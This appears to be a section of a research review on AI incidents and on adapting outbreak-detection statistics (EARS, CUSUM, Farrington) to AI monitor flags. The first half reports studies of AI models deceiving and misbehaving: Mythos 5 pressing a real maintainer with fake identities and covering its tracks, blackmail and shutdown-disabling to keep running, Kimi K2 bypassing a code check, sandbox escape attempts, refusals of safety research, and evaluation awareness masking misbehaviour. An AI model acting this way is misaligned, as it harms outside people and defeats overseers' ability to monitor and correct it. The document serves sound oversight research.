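It is still uncertain whether Mythos 5 knew it was doing wrong. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. When it conceded a small chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. Its internal activity contained a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions where it described its surroundings as simulated.

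We would expect these findings if Mythos 5 had suppressed a doubt, but they might also come from a model that has no settled belief and says different things depending on how someone asks. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. The resampling results are more secure because they show what the model's behaviour depended on, even if nobody can say what it privately thought.

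### Alarming behaviour with a benign cause

Before the 2026 incidents, researchers who looked closely at alarming behaviour had mostly found a less alarming explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten such cases, including DeepSeek R1's deliberately low scores and Opus 4.5's invented search results.

In one case, models solving maths problems were told that their machine would shut down. They sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to. This looked like self-preservation, a long-standing worry about advanced AI because a model that tries to keep itself running might resist correction.

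Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed a more mundane explanation. The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but they could not obey both, and nobody had told them which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made it clear that the shutdown instruction did, the models stopped resisting.

This was a good test because the explanations predicted different results. Clearer priorities should remove confusion, but a model determined to survive would have as much reason to resist as before. However, a milder wish to keep running that gives way to a direct order could also produce the result. Even if the benign explanation is right, the models put finishing a task ahead of accepting human control when the two conflicted, which a developer would want to fix.

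The blackmail case gave a model acting as an agent the information that it faced deletion and the means to blackmail a person who could prevent the deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed the person in 86% of runs. Its prompt included a sentence instructing it to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that sentence, the rate fell to 18%.

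The drop shows that the 86% largely reflected the prompt, so it is a poor guide to how often the model would resort to blackmail in other settings. The drop is much weaker evidence about the motive, because two different explanations predict it. A model with no wish to survive might take the sentence as a hint about how to play the scene, and a model with such a wish might need the sentence to notice that deletion threatened it. The model also still chose blackmail in 18% of runs without the sentence, which needs explaining too.

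Another experiment, by Macar and colleagues, bears more directly on the motive. It found that sentences about self-preservation in models' written reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate of blackmail. If a wish to survive was driving the decision through that reasoning, those sentences should have mattered. But the wish could still have influenced the decision without appearing in the text, which is the usual limit of chain-of-thought evidence.

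Other cases on the list involve models that misread their surroundings. Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one specified tool after that tool malfunctioned. It followed the rule once its instructions explained what to do if the tool malfunctioned. Claude models that refused to help with certain safety research may have suspected an attempt to trick them. Similar refusals appear in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part.

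We cannot use the ten cases to estimate how often alarming behaviour is benign, because the researchers chose them to show that it can be. Some of the cases are also not clearly benign. The researchers attribute Claude Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions to excessive zeal in completing a user's goals, but Anthropic's September assessment cites reckless actions by the same model as an earlier form of the misalignment in its incidents. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes seemed to think it was in a simulation without consequences where it should play along. Mythos 5 gave a similar reason for attacking real systems, so a belief that sounds harmless in a test may not be benign.

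### The Kimi K2 investigation

The forensics researchers studied Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by giving it a small job in a software library. They asked it to install a check that runs automatically before anyone saves changes to the shared code, add a marker file, and save that file. The check looks for type errors, a kind of programming error. The library already contained a great many of them, so the check blocked the model's own change.

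Kimi K2 could fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, or that its approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers first tested whether the model took the shortcut out of laziness or because it misunderstood the job. If it was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there was less work to avoid, and the rate did fall steadily as they reduced the number of errors. If it had misunderstood the job, then when asked about the same situation as an outside observer, it should sometimes answer that the errors were better left alone, but it never did.

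They then looked for misalignment by giving Kimi K2 a chance to hide what it had done. It could choose how much of its work a reviewer would inspect, and only the broader option would reveal the shortcut. A model that knew it was cheating should choose the narrower option more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly, but Kimi K2 did not.

The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they could easily be wrong. The model may have suspected a test or misunderstood the review options, or it may be willing to cut corners but not to hide having done so. If a misaligned model would show a sign only some of the time, failing to find that sign should lower suspicion only a little, as in the odds calculation.

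Kimi K2 consistently answered that the errors should not be left when it was asked about the job as an outsider, yet it left them in 13% of its own runs. Mythos 5 also judged evidence better in isolation than in the middle of a task. A model's good judgement when asked is therefore weak evidence that it used that judgement when it acted.

### The critique of scheming research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers at UK AISI argued that much of the research on scheming had been too quick to find sinister motives. They compared it with the search for language in apes in the 1970s, when some researchers read human traits into their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. They saw similar habits in scheming research, writing that studies often have no control condition and that researchers describe the results in terms of what a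 model "wants" or "intends" without showing that such words are justified.

The blackmail case shows why controls matter. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed at a rate of 86% with one version of the prompt and 18% with another, so the first figure alone could be mistaken for a general fact about the model. A headline about a model that blackmails people to survive will reach many more readers than the later correction.

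Later research has answered parts of this critique, though not always in direct reply. Researchers have largely accepted its points about method. The experiments on DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Mythos 5 all compare versions of a situation that differ in one respect. The forensics researchers also agree that sensational claims do harm by making people less likely to believe a genuine case.

They defend talk of motives on practical grounds. By a motive they mean a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many situations, whether or not the model has anything like a human wish. "Kimi K2 avoids work" is such a claim, and it led to a falsifiable prediction about the number of errors. They concede that the approach may fail, since one part of a model might drive an action while another represents it as wrong, which would make it unclear what "the model" intended.

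Another reply is that AI agents now also misbehave outside scenarios written by researchers. Anthropic (2026) mentions an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, to make him reverse his rejection of its contribution. This is an anecdote too, and does not show how common such behaviour is, but nobody designed the situation to produce it.

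A sceptic can reasonably demand only so much proof. A capable misaligned model would probably act where it had a plausible excuse, so its misconduct would resemble the benign cases. A team that waits for a case with no possible innocent explanation may wait until the model has done serious damage.

### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

UK AISI, the institute behind the critique, also had to explain the Mythos 5 incident that it disclosed in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The institute had allowed the models internet access and switched off their developers' cybersecurity filters. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

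In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer into accepting the change. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

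A harness fault explains part of this. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but in others it had the information it needed and misbehaved anyway. The editing is also ambiguous. The Kimi K2 researchers had looked for attempts to cover up as a sign of misalignment, but an agent that believed it was deceiving simulated people in an exercise would also have tried to cover up what it had done. In August, the institute said that it could not yet be certain what the agent had believed.

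During long runs, software routinely replaces the growing transcript with a summary so that the model can continue. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the malicious change, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The researchers used simulated replies in place of the internet.

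With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. With 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

In Anthropic's experiment, a single plain statement was enough to stop the original attack. The results may differ because of where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model had seen, whereas the institute's clarifications were part of a long summary. Anthropic had also found that even a direct instruction has less effect after a few turns. In both experiments, the model responded more to a clear prohibition than to signs that its target was real.

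Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the arguments Mythos 5 gave when they asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, as a sign that the maintainer was part of the test. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the file could not show whether the maintainer was real or simulated. In 12% of answers, it cited the correct year, 2026, as it had in Anthropic's incident.

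The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this one-sidedness as evidence of motivated reasoning. This is fairly persuasive, particularly as less capable Claude models made fewer such errors. But the maintainer was a real person, so a model arguing that the maintainer was real had plenty of good evidence and little need for bad arguments. A stronger test would include a simulated maintainer and check whether the errors still favoured simulation.

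Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did. This is another reason to ask a question in several ways before relying on the answers.

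### Why newer models behave better

Anthropic and the institute both tested whether newer Claude models would do the same things in simulations. The newer models did much better than Mythos 5.

| Behaviour in simulated tests | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to break out of a sandbox (Anthropic) | 59% | 15% | 0% |
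| Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (UK AISI) | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

In its September assessment, Anthropic suggests that better training is responsible. It had removed or repaired training tasks that rewarded cheating, and added tasks in which the right response is to accept failure. Its best evidence is a copy of Mythos 5 that it later retrained with more of these tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, that copy averaged about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point, averaged about 4.1. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning when it trained the newer models, so it could not have tuned them to do well on this measure.

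Järviniemi and colleagues are less willing to credit training, and conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. In their test, Mythos 5 wondered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so far more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. The improvement might therefore come from better recognition of tests, in which case it could disappear in real use.

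XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organisations. In September, however, Anthropic offered its explanation as a hypothesis and warned that models may behave better when they recognise an evaluation. The two explanations are also compatible, since training could have made the models both more careful and more suspicious.

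Awareness can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its surroundings are fake. Whenever Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's hacking exercise, they had correctly described the situation as simulated. This may partly explain why Mythos 5.1 did so much worse there than in the institute's test, but Anthropic also counted more kinds of action and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke them.

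Evaluators would be wrong to disregard a model's harmful actions just because it correctly recognised a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that OpenAI also found models voicing the suspicion that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says that nothing is real.

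Some of Anthropic's evidence is harder to explain by the models' awareness that a setting is artificial. Anthropic took transcripts of the actual incidents, which contained replies from the real internet, and had newer models continue them from just before the harmful decisions. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. But in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Each rerun also lasted only one turn and began with another model's actions, so it shows little about what the newer models would have done from the start.

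Researchers could better separate the explanations by running Anthropic's retrained copy of Mythos 5 and the released model through the same scenarios and measuring how often each suspects an alignment test. If the retrained copy attacks less but is no more suspicious, the training probably reduced the attacks. If it attacks less only when it suspects a test, recognizing the test is the more likely explanation. Researchers would have to question the models afterwards as well as read their reasoning, because Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs but identified one in 45% of its answers when the institute asked what the exercise was for.

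## Statistical thresholds: how they work and how well they perform

Experiments like these can take days, so a team cannot run them for every flag its monitors raise. Aberration thresholds help the team decide when to run them. If the team sets the threshold in advance, it doesn't have to decide under pressure whether nine flags is a lot. Crossing the threshold shows only that the count is unusual, and the team still has to find out why.

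### The EARS methods

The CDC designed its Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) for places with almost no past data, such as a city about to host the Olympic Games. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, give the formulas for its three methods, C1, C2 and C3. C1 compares today's count with those of the previous seven days:

C1 = (today's count − mean of the previous 7 days) ÷ standard deviation of those 7 days

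C1 raises an alarm when its value is above 3. Suppose a monitor flags 4, 6, 5, 3, 5, 4 and 6 transcripts on seven consecutive days. The mean is 4.71 and the standard deviation is 1.11, which puts the threshold at 8.05 transcripts. If the monitor flags 9 transcripts on the eighth day, C1 is 3.85 and the team gets an alarm.

Seven days are too few to measure a standard deviation well, so a count three standard deviations above the mean is weaker evidence than it sounds. If flags arrive independently at a steady average of 4.71 a day, their standard deviation should be about the square root of 4.71, or 2.17. The counts in the example week happened to vary unusually little. With a standard deviation of 2.17, the threshold would be 11.2, and chance alone would produce 9 or more flags on about one day in 20. The alarm is still a good reason to read the transcripts, but it is weak evidence that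 the agent has changed.

C2 uses the same formula but leaves a gap of two days between the baseline and today, so that the first days of an outbreak don't raise the threshold. C3 combines three days of C2 results:

C3 = the sum of max(0, C2 − 1) for today and the previous two days

C3 raises an alarm when it exceeds 2. Three days in a row at two standard deviations above the mean give a C3 of 3, which raises an alarm even though no single day would have set off C2.

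### Slow rises and the cumulative sum

C1 is poor at detecting a gradual increase because each day's count soon becomes part of the baseline. For example, the eighth day might bring 6 flags instead of 9, after which the count rises slowly.

| Day | Flags | C1 threshold | Cumulative sum (alarm above 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 8.05 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 7 | 8.46 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7 | 9.18 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 8 | 9.96 | 6.2 |
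| 12 | 8 | 10.18 | 8.7 |
| 13 | 9 | 10.76 | 12.0 |
| 14 | 9 | 10.62 | 15.4 |
| 15 | 10 | 11.05 | 19.6 |
| 16 | 10 | 11.62 | 23.9 |
| 17 | 11 | 12.05 | 29.0 |

By day 17, the monitor flags more than twice as many transcripts a day as in the first week, yet C1 has never raised an alarm. C2 would also have missed the rise, but C3 would have caught it on day 12. If the team had kept the first week as a fixed baseline, the threshold would have stayed at 8.05 and the 9 flags on day 13 would have exceeded it.

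The last column shows a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It adds up small excesses over time:

new sum = max(0, old sum + (today's count − baseline mean) ÷ standard deviation − *k*)

In the table, the baseline is the first week and *k* is 0.5. On an ordinary day, the count is about average and subtracting *k* pulls the sum towards zero. If the count stays even one standard deviation above average, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day until it crosses the alarm level, which happens here on day 11. With a standard deviation of 2.17 instead of the first week's unusually small 1.11, the CUSUM still raises an alarm, on day 13, while a fixed single-day threshold of 11.2 would still not have raised one by day 17.

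A team sets *k* to about half the smallest increase it wants to catch quickly. It then chooses an alarm level that gives a tolerable average time between false alarms. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains this choice for a chart used to monitor an image classifier. In the simulations by Fricker and colleagues, alarm levels between 2.9 and 4.2 gave one false alarm every 100 days on average. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring for medical AI, also recommends CUSUM for subtle, gradual changes. If someone had been counting instances of unauthorised communication during one of OpenAI's training runs, a CUSUM might have caught the rise that OpenAI only found afterwards.

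A moving baseline can also hide a second outbreak. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) applied C1 to German salmonella reports from 2011, when contaminated sprouts caused an outbreak. Afterwards, the threshold was so high that C1 would have missed a smaller outbreak.

A chart with a fixed baseline, by contrast, will keep raising alarms after an ordinary change until someone corrects the baseline. If a company doubles its number of runs, for example, flags will double too. Fricker and colleagues handled such changes by predicting each day's count from the previous weeks and applying the CUSUM to the prediction errors.

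### The Farrington method

Many diseases have seasons, so a normal count for January may be alarming in July. The method that health authorities in England and Wales have used since the early 1990s allows for this. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, describe its steps:

1. Take the counts from the same time of year in each of the past five years, using the matching week and the three weeks on either side. This gives 35 weeks.
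2. Fit a model of the expected count *μ*, in which log *μ* = *θ* + *βt*. Here *t* is time and *β* is a trend, which the method leaves out if the data show no clear one. The variance is *φμ*, where *φ* is above 1 if the counts vary more than independent cases would.
3. Give less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks don't inflate the expected count.
4. Calculate the threshold *U* = *μ*[1 + (2*z* ÷ 3*μ*) × √(*φμ* + *v*)]^(3/2). Here *v* is the variance of the estimate of *μ*, and *z* is usually 2.58, which aims for a false alarm in one quiet week out of 200.
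5. Calculate the exceedance score, (count − *μ*) ÷ (*U* − *μ*). Flag the disease if the score is at least 1 and there have been at least five cases in the past four weeks.

If a team expects 10 cases, with *φ* = 1.5 and *v* = 1, the threshold is about 21.9. A count of 24 then scores 1.18 and a count of 16 scores 0.5. The scores also let epidemiologists rank alarms for very different diseases and start with the most extreme.

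The original version raised too many false alarms. In *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012) blame this in particular on its use of too few baseline weeks and the low weight it gave to high counts that were often just ordinary variation. Giving those counts little weight made the expected count and its variance too low, which made the threshold too low. The improved version uses all of the past five years, models the seasons with ten separate levels, and always includes a trend. It reduces the weight of a past week only if its count was far more extreme than the original version required. As Salmon and colleagues implement it, it also leaves the most recent 26 weeks out of the baseline, so that an outbreak already under way does not raise the threshold and escape detection.

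An AI company will rarely have five years of comparable counts, but it can still borrow some of these ideas, such as leaving a gap before the current period, giving past incidents less weight and scoring alarms to rank them.

### How well the methods detect outbreaks

Researchers mostly test these methods on simulated data, because nobody knows exactly when every real outbreak began. Hutwagner and colleagues found that C1 detected 60% of simulated outbreaks, C2 71% and C3 82%, with the lowest rates for one-day spikes. In data with no outbreaks, C1 and C2 raised a false alarm on about 3% of days and C3 on about 5%. At 3%, a team would get about ten false alarms a year for each measure it watches.

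Hutwagner and colleagues concluded that methods with short baselines did as well as those that need years of data. Fricker and colleagues disagree. They adjusted every method to give one false alarm per 100 days on average, so that none could look better by raising more alarms. In one scenario with medium-sized outbreaks, C1 and C2 caught only about 25% to 35% of outbreaks, while a CUSUM with a 56-day baseline caught nearly 80% of the longest ones, which lasted 15 days. With the largest outbreaks, C1 missed more of the long ones than of the shorter ones, because days from the outbreak had entered its baseline. Equal false alarm rates make this comparison fairer, although the simulated outbreaks grew and faded gradually, which suits a CUSUM.

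CUSUM looks much worse in a larger comparison. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) tested 21 methods on simulated weekly counts, using recommended or default settings. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Quiet weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Outbreaks detected in the first week | Alarms that fell in an outbreak |
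|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43% | 34% | 58% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 57% | 46% | 45% |
| C1 | 6.9% | 66% | 57% | 21% |
| C2 | 8.5% | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| C3 | 7.4% | 54% | 9% | 25% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 81% | 71% | 10% |

A chart that raises a false alarm in 44% of quiet weeks raises too many to be useful. Fricker and colleagues had tuned their CUSUM to the data, which probably explains much of the difference, so an AI team should not use a CUSUM with its software's default settings. Bédubourg and Le Strat conclude that no single method performed well enough for a large surveillance system and suggest combining several.

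Tests on real counts show the same trade-off. To know where the outbreaks were, Enki and colleagues took 20 years of English and Welsh data, separated the apparent outbreaks from the background, shifted them forward by a year and added them back. The original Farrington method raised a false alarm in 1.63% of quiet weeks and detected 57% of outbreaks. Two improved versions cut false alarms to 0.76% and 0.87% but detected only 51% and 53% of outbreaks. For detected outbreaks lasting 11 weeks or more, they also took over 2.4 weeks on average to raise an alarm, compared with 1.3 weeks for the original. The health agency still adopted one of the new versions. Across the 959 diseases compared, halving the false alarms meant checking roughly 7 a week instead of 16.

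All three versions detected only about half of the outbreaks that lasted a single week, but more than 80% of those that lasted at least seven. A chart that shows no alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, especially if the problem was brief. Results can be better in a single building. *Lean back and wait for the alarm?* tested six methods on seven real hospital outbreaks of infections not normally present, and five of the methods detected all seven. With infections that were always present at some level, the methods raised too many false alarms in 9 of 42 tests.

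### What English hospitals found after an alert

The best evidence on whether alarms are worth investigating, which simulations cannot show, comes from Imperial College London. Imperial has run CUSUM charts on English hospital deaths since 2007 and helped prompt the Mid Staffordshire investigation. It monitors 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at each hospital trust, and sets the threshold on each chart so that chance alone should trigger a false alarm about once in 1,000 years.

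Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, count 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. They examined what happened after 204 of these. The regulator pursued 154, and the hospitals' own reviews reported that:

- care could have been better in 69% of cases
- failings in care might have affected patients' outcomes in 25%
- there were problems with coding in 50%, often together with problems in care.

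These figures suggest that most alerts led to something worth fixing, but they don't show that the charts had found unusually bad care. Nobody reviewed similar notes from hospitals without an alert, and Cecil and colleagues mention another study that found avoidable deaths in every hospital it sampled. Reviewers who look closely at the notes of patients who died will often find something to improve. An AI team that reads transcripts only after an alarm will have the same problem, so it should also read some from periods without alarms for comparison.

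The regulator was also less likely to pursue a repeat alert. It pursued 44% of alerts when the hospital had already had one for the same condition within a year, compared with 79% of other alerts. It may have had good reasons, such as an investigation already in progress, but it rarely recorded them. Repeat alerts did lead to reports of poor care less often (52% compared with 75%), though the numbers were small.

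The median time from crossing the threshold to sending the alert letter was 15 weeks, mainly because gathering and processing the data was slow, which a better formula would not fix. AI companies can count flags within minutes, so most of their delay is likely to come from deciding what to do.

*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) reports that death rates fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but a 38% drop appeared immediately, before the alert letters had arrived. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. Part of the drop is probably regression to the mean, because an alert tends to come when chance has pushed a rate unusually high, and the rate usually falls back afterward. For the same reason, a team that rewrites a prompt after an alarm should expect somewhat fewer flags even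 if the new prompt made no difference. It can check the prompt's effect by running the old and new prompts side by side.

### Rare events in AI testing

Before using any of these methods, a team has to record how many runs it made as well as how many it flagged. Germany reported more campylobacter infections during an *E. coli* outbreak in 2011, and Salmon and colleagues suggest that this was because doctors were testing more patients. The reporting system recorded only positive results, so nobody could correct for the extra tests. An AI team that compares raw counts could likewise see a false increase after running more tests or switching to a more sensitive monitor.

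The most worrying behaviours may be so rare that the team has never seen them. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. A team that has seen no cases in 10,000 runs can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million runs in real use would produce about 300 cases.

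C1 doesn't work well when events are rare. After seven days without an event, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so any event crosses the threshold. If a single event is serious enough to act on, the team doesn't need a statistical threshold. For milder events, it can compare two batches of runs. For example, the first 10,000 runs might contain no events and the next 10,000 might contain two. If the rate has not changed, each event was equally likely to fall in either batch, so both would fall in the second batch a quarter of the time. It would take five events, all in the second batch, to bring this chance below 5%. Chance is therefore often a reasonable explanation for a few rare events, but the rate could also have risen severalfold without the team being able to tell.

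### Many measures and repeated runs

A company might watch 100 measures, such as refusals, deleted files and outside connections. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The English mortality system has the same problem on a larger scale. It covers about 135 trusts and 122 groups, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate for each combination would produce roughly 17 chance alerts a year. Cecil and colleagues estimate that 19% of the alerts in their three-year study may have been due to chance.

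The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of measures. Keeping the total at 1% would leave each of the 100 measures a rate of only 0.01%. *An Algorithm for Early Outbreak Detection in Multiple Data Streams* warns that such corrections can be far too conservative and so miss real changes. *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits a team that has time to check ten alarms and find that one or two are false. The English practice of ranking alarms by exceedance score is cruder but easy to run.

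When a team tracks many measures, it can test the convenient explanation that "something always looks high" by comparing the number of alarms with the number expected by chance. If 100 independent measures each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the team should expect about one false alarm a day, and five or more on only about 0.3% of days. Related measures tend to rise together, though, so five alarms from five ways of counting network requests may amount to a single alarm.

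Runs can also depend on each other. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, each model made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, which gives 710 runs. If one task tempts a model to cheat and another doesn't, ten attempts at the same task provide less information than single attempts at ten tasks. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With a correlation of 0.5, the 710 runs are worth only about 129.

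Suppose the 10,000 runs without an event were 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks. If the behaviour depends entirely on the task, the team has only 100 independent observations, so it can rule out only that more than about 3% of tasks provoke the behaviour. For rare behaviours, adding new tasks usually helps more than repeating old ones.

AI teams could adapt a public health model for grouped counts. In *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine (2023) extended the improved Farrington method to monitor sick leave at many companies at once. Their model gives each site its own usual level. An AI team could treat each task or customer as a site, so that a task that always produces many flags doesn't raise an alarm every day.

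### New models and models that recognise tests

A new model can make the old baseline meaningless. In the UK AISI tests, one model used idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of its messages, while most of the others used almost none. If a company switched between models that differed this much, many of its charts would jump on the first day, and the convenient explanation, that the model is new, would be correct.

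It is better to run both models on the same tasks with the same monitor. Suppose the old model produces 12 flags in 4,000 runs and the new one produces 24 in the same number of runs. If their rates were equal, each of the 36 flags would be equally likely to come from either model, and the new one would produce 24 or more only about 3% of the time. This again assumes that the runs are independent.

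The team could instead build a new baseline from the new model's first weeks, but this would treat any fault present from the beginning as normal. Comparing each model only with its predecessor is also risky. If the flag rate rises 20% with every release, it will be about 2.5 times as high after five releases, though each increase may look like noise. Mythos 5's slightly lower alignment scores, for example, looked like noise to Anthropic. A team can guard against this by keeping one old model as a permanent reference and running any new monitor on saved transcripts from older models.

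Evaluation awareness causes a different problem, because it can make a chart improve just because the model suspects a test more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of every 1,000 runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If the share of runs in which it suspects a test rises from 20% to 80%, its measured rate will fall by 75%, from 1.6 to 0.4 per 1,000, even though it behaves the same as before when it doesn't suspect a test.

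Disease surveillance can mostly ignore falling counts, and a standard CUSUM detects only increases. An AI team should add a second CUSUM for decreases, because a sudden fall may mean that the model has learned to recognise the test or that the monitor has stopped working. The team could also chart test runs and real use separately, since a fall in tests without a matching fall in real use would suggest that the model recognises the tests. This comparison is rough because real users' requests differ from test prompts, and a model may also suspect a test in real use.

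### Early trials on language models

Researchers have only recently begun to apply these methods to language models, and the early results are not encouraging. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether control charts could detect a decline in quality during long conversations. The researchers tuned their rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The CUSUM chart detected the decline in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold on a different measure detected it in 11 and 16 of the 18, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that had no planned decline.

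These samples are small, but they suggest that a team should set new thresholds for each model. The study also found that when conversation history accumulated, quality fell from the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. An agent starting a long job could have the same problem. The team would then need a baseline from outside the run, such as the performance of fresh copies of the model on the same task.

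*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting when a measured score changes. It lists the users' requests, the tools, the documents a model can search and the safety rules as possible sources of the change, along with the model itself. It also notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or face adversaries who adapt.

Teams also tend to check results as they come in and stop when they like what they see. This invalidates an ordinary statistical test, because repeating the test often enough will eventually produce a false alarm. Sequential tests based on betting solve this problem, and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) develops them for unstructured data.

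Suppose the baseline is one flag per 100 runs and the team wants to know if the rate has doubled. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. After each flagged run, they multiply the stake by 0.02 ÷ 0.01, or 2, and after each clean run by 0.98 ÷ 0.99. If the rate is still 1%, the stake stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. Eight flags in 200 runs would bring the stake to about 36 and raise an alarm, while seven would bring it to about 18.

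The logarithm of this stake is closely related to a CUSUM. The main difference is that a CUSUM never falls below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay its response to a later change. The betting test is therefore better suited to a single evaluation, and the CUSUM to continuous monitoring. Both assume that the baseline rate is correct and that runs are independent, and AI teams will find these assumptions the hardest to meet.

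### Pooling closed cases

Thresholds work only if explained anomalies stay in the count. Suppose the team in the first example investigates its flags each day, finds harmless explanations for a few and deletes those from the chart. The CUSUM may then stay at zero even as the number of flags doubles. The baseline week's count included harmless flags, so later counts must include them too.

Doubt also accumulates across closed cases. Suppose a team closes five independent cases, each time judging that the cause was 90% likely to be benign. Each decision may be reasonable, but the chance that all five causes were benign is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one was not. With 20 such cases, that chance rises to 88%, and the team should expect about two of its explanations to be wrong.

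The cases may not be independent. If the team closed all five because of the same belief about its harness, the five decisions could all be right or all be wrong. In that extreme case, there is a 90% chance that all five cases were benign and a 10% chance that none were. Whatever the dependence, the chance that at least one was not benign lies between 10% and 50%, but a team that looks at each case separately will see only the 10% chance for that case.

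Pooling can also be misused. A 41% chance that at least one of five cases was not benign doesn't show which one it was, and five weak suspicions don't add up to proof against a model. The court in the de Berk case made a similar mistake when it used one apparent poisoning to strengthen weaker evidence about other deaths. The calculation is better used to decide when to reopen a group of cases and look for something they share, such as the same tool or kind of obstacle.

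The 90% figure is a judgement, which the team can test by having someone re-examine a random sample of closed cases more thoroughly. If the figure is accurate, about 3 in 30 cases should turn out not to be benign. If 7 or more do, which would happen by chance less than 3% of the time, the team has been too confident in its explanations.

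## Rules that make an investigation mandatory, and what is known of their effects
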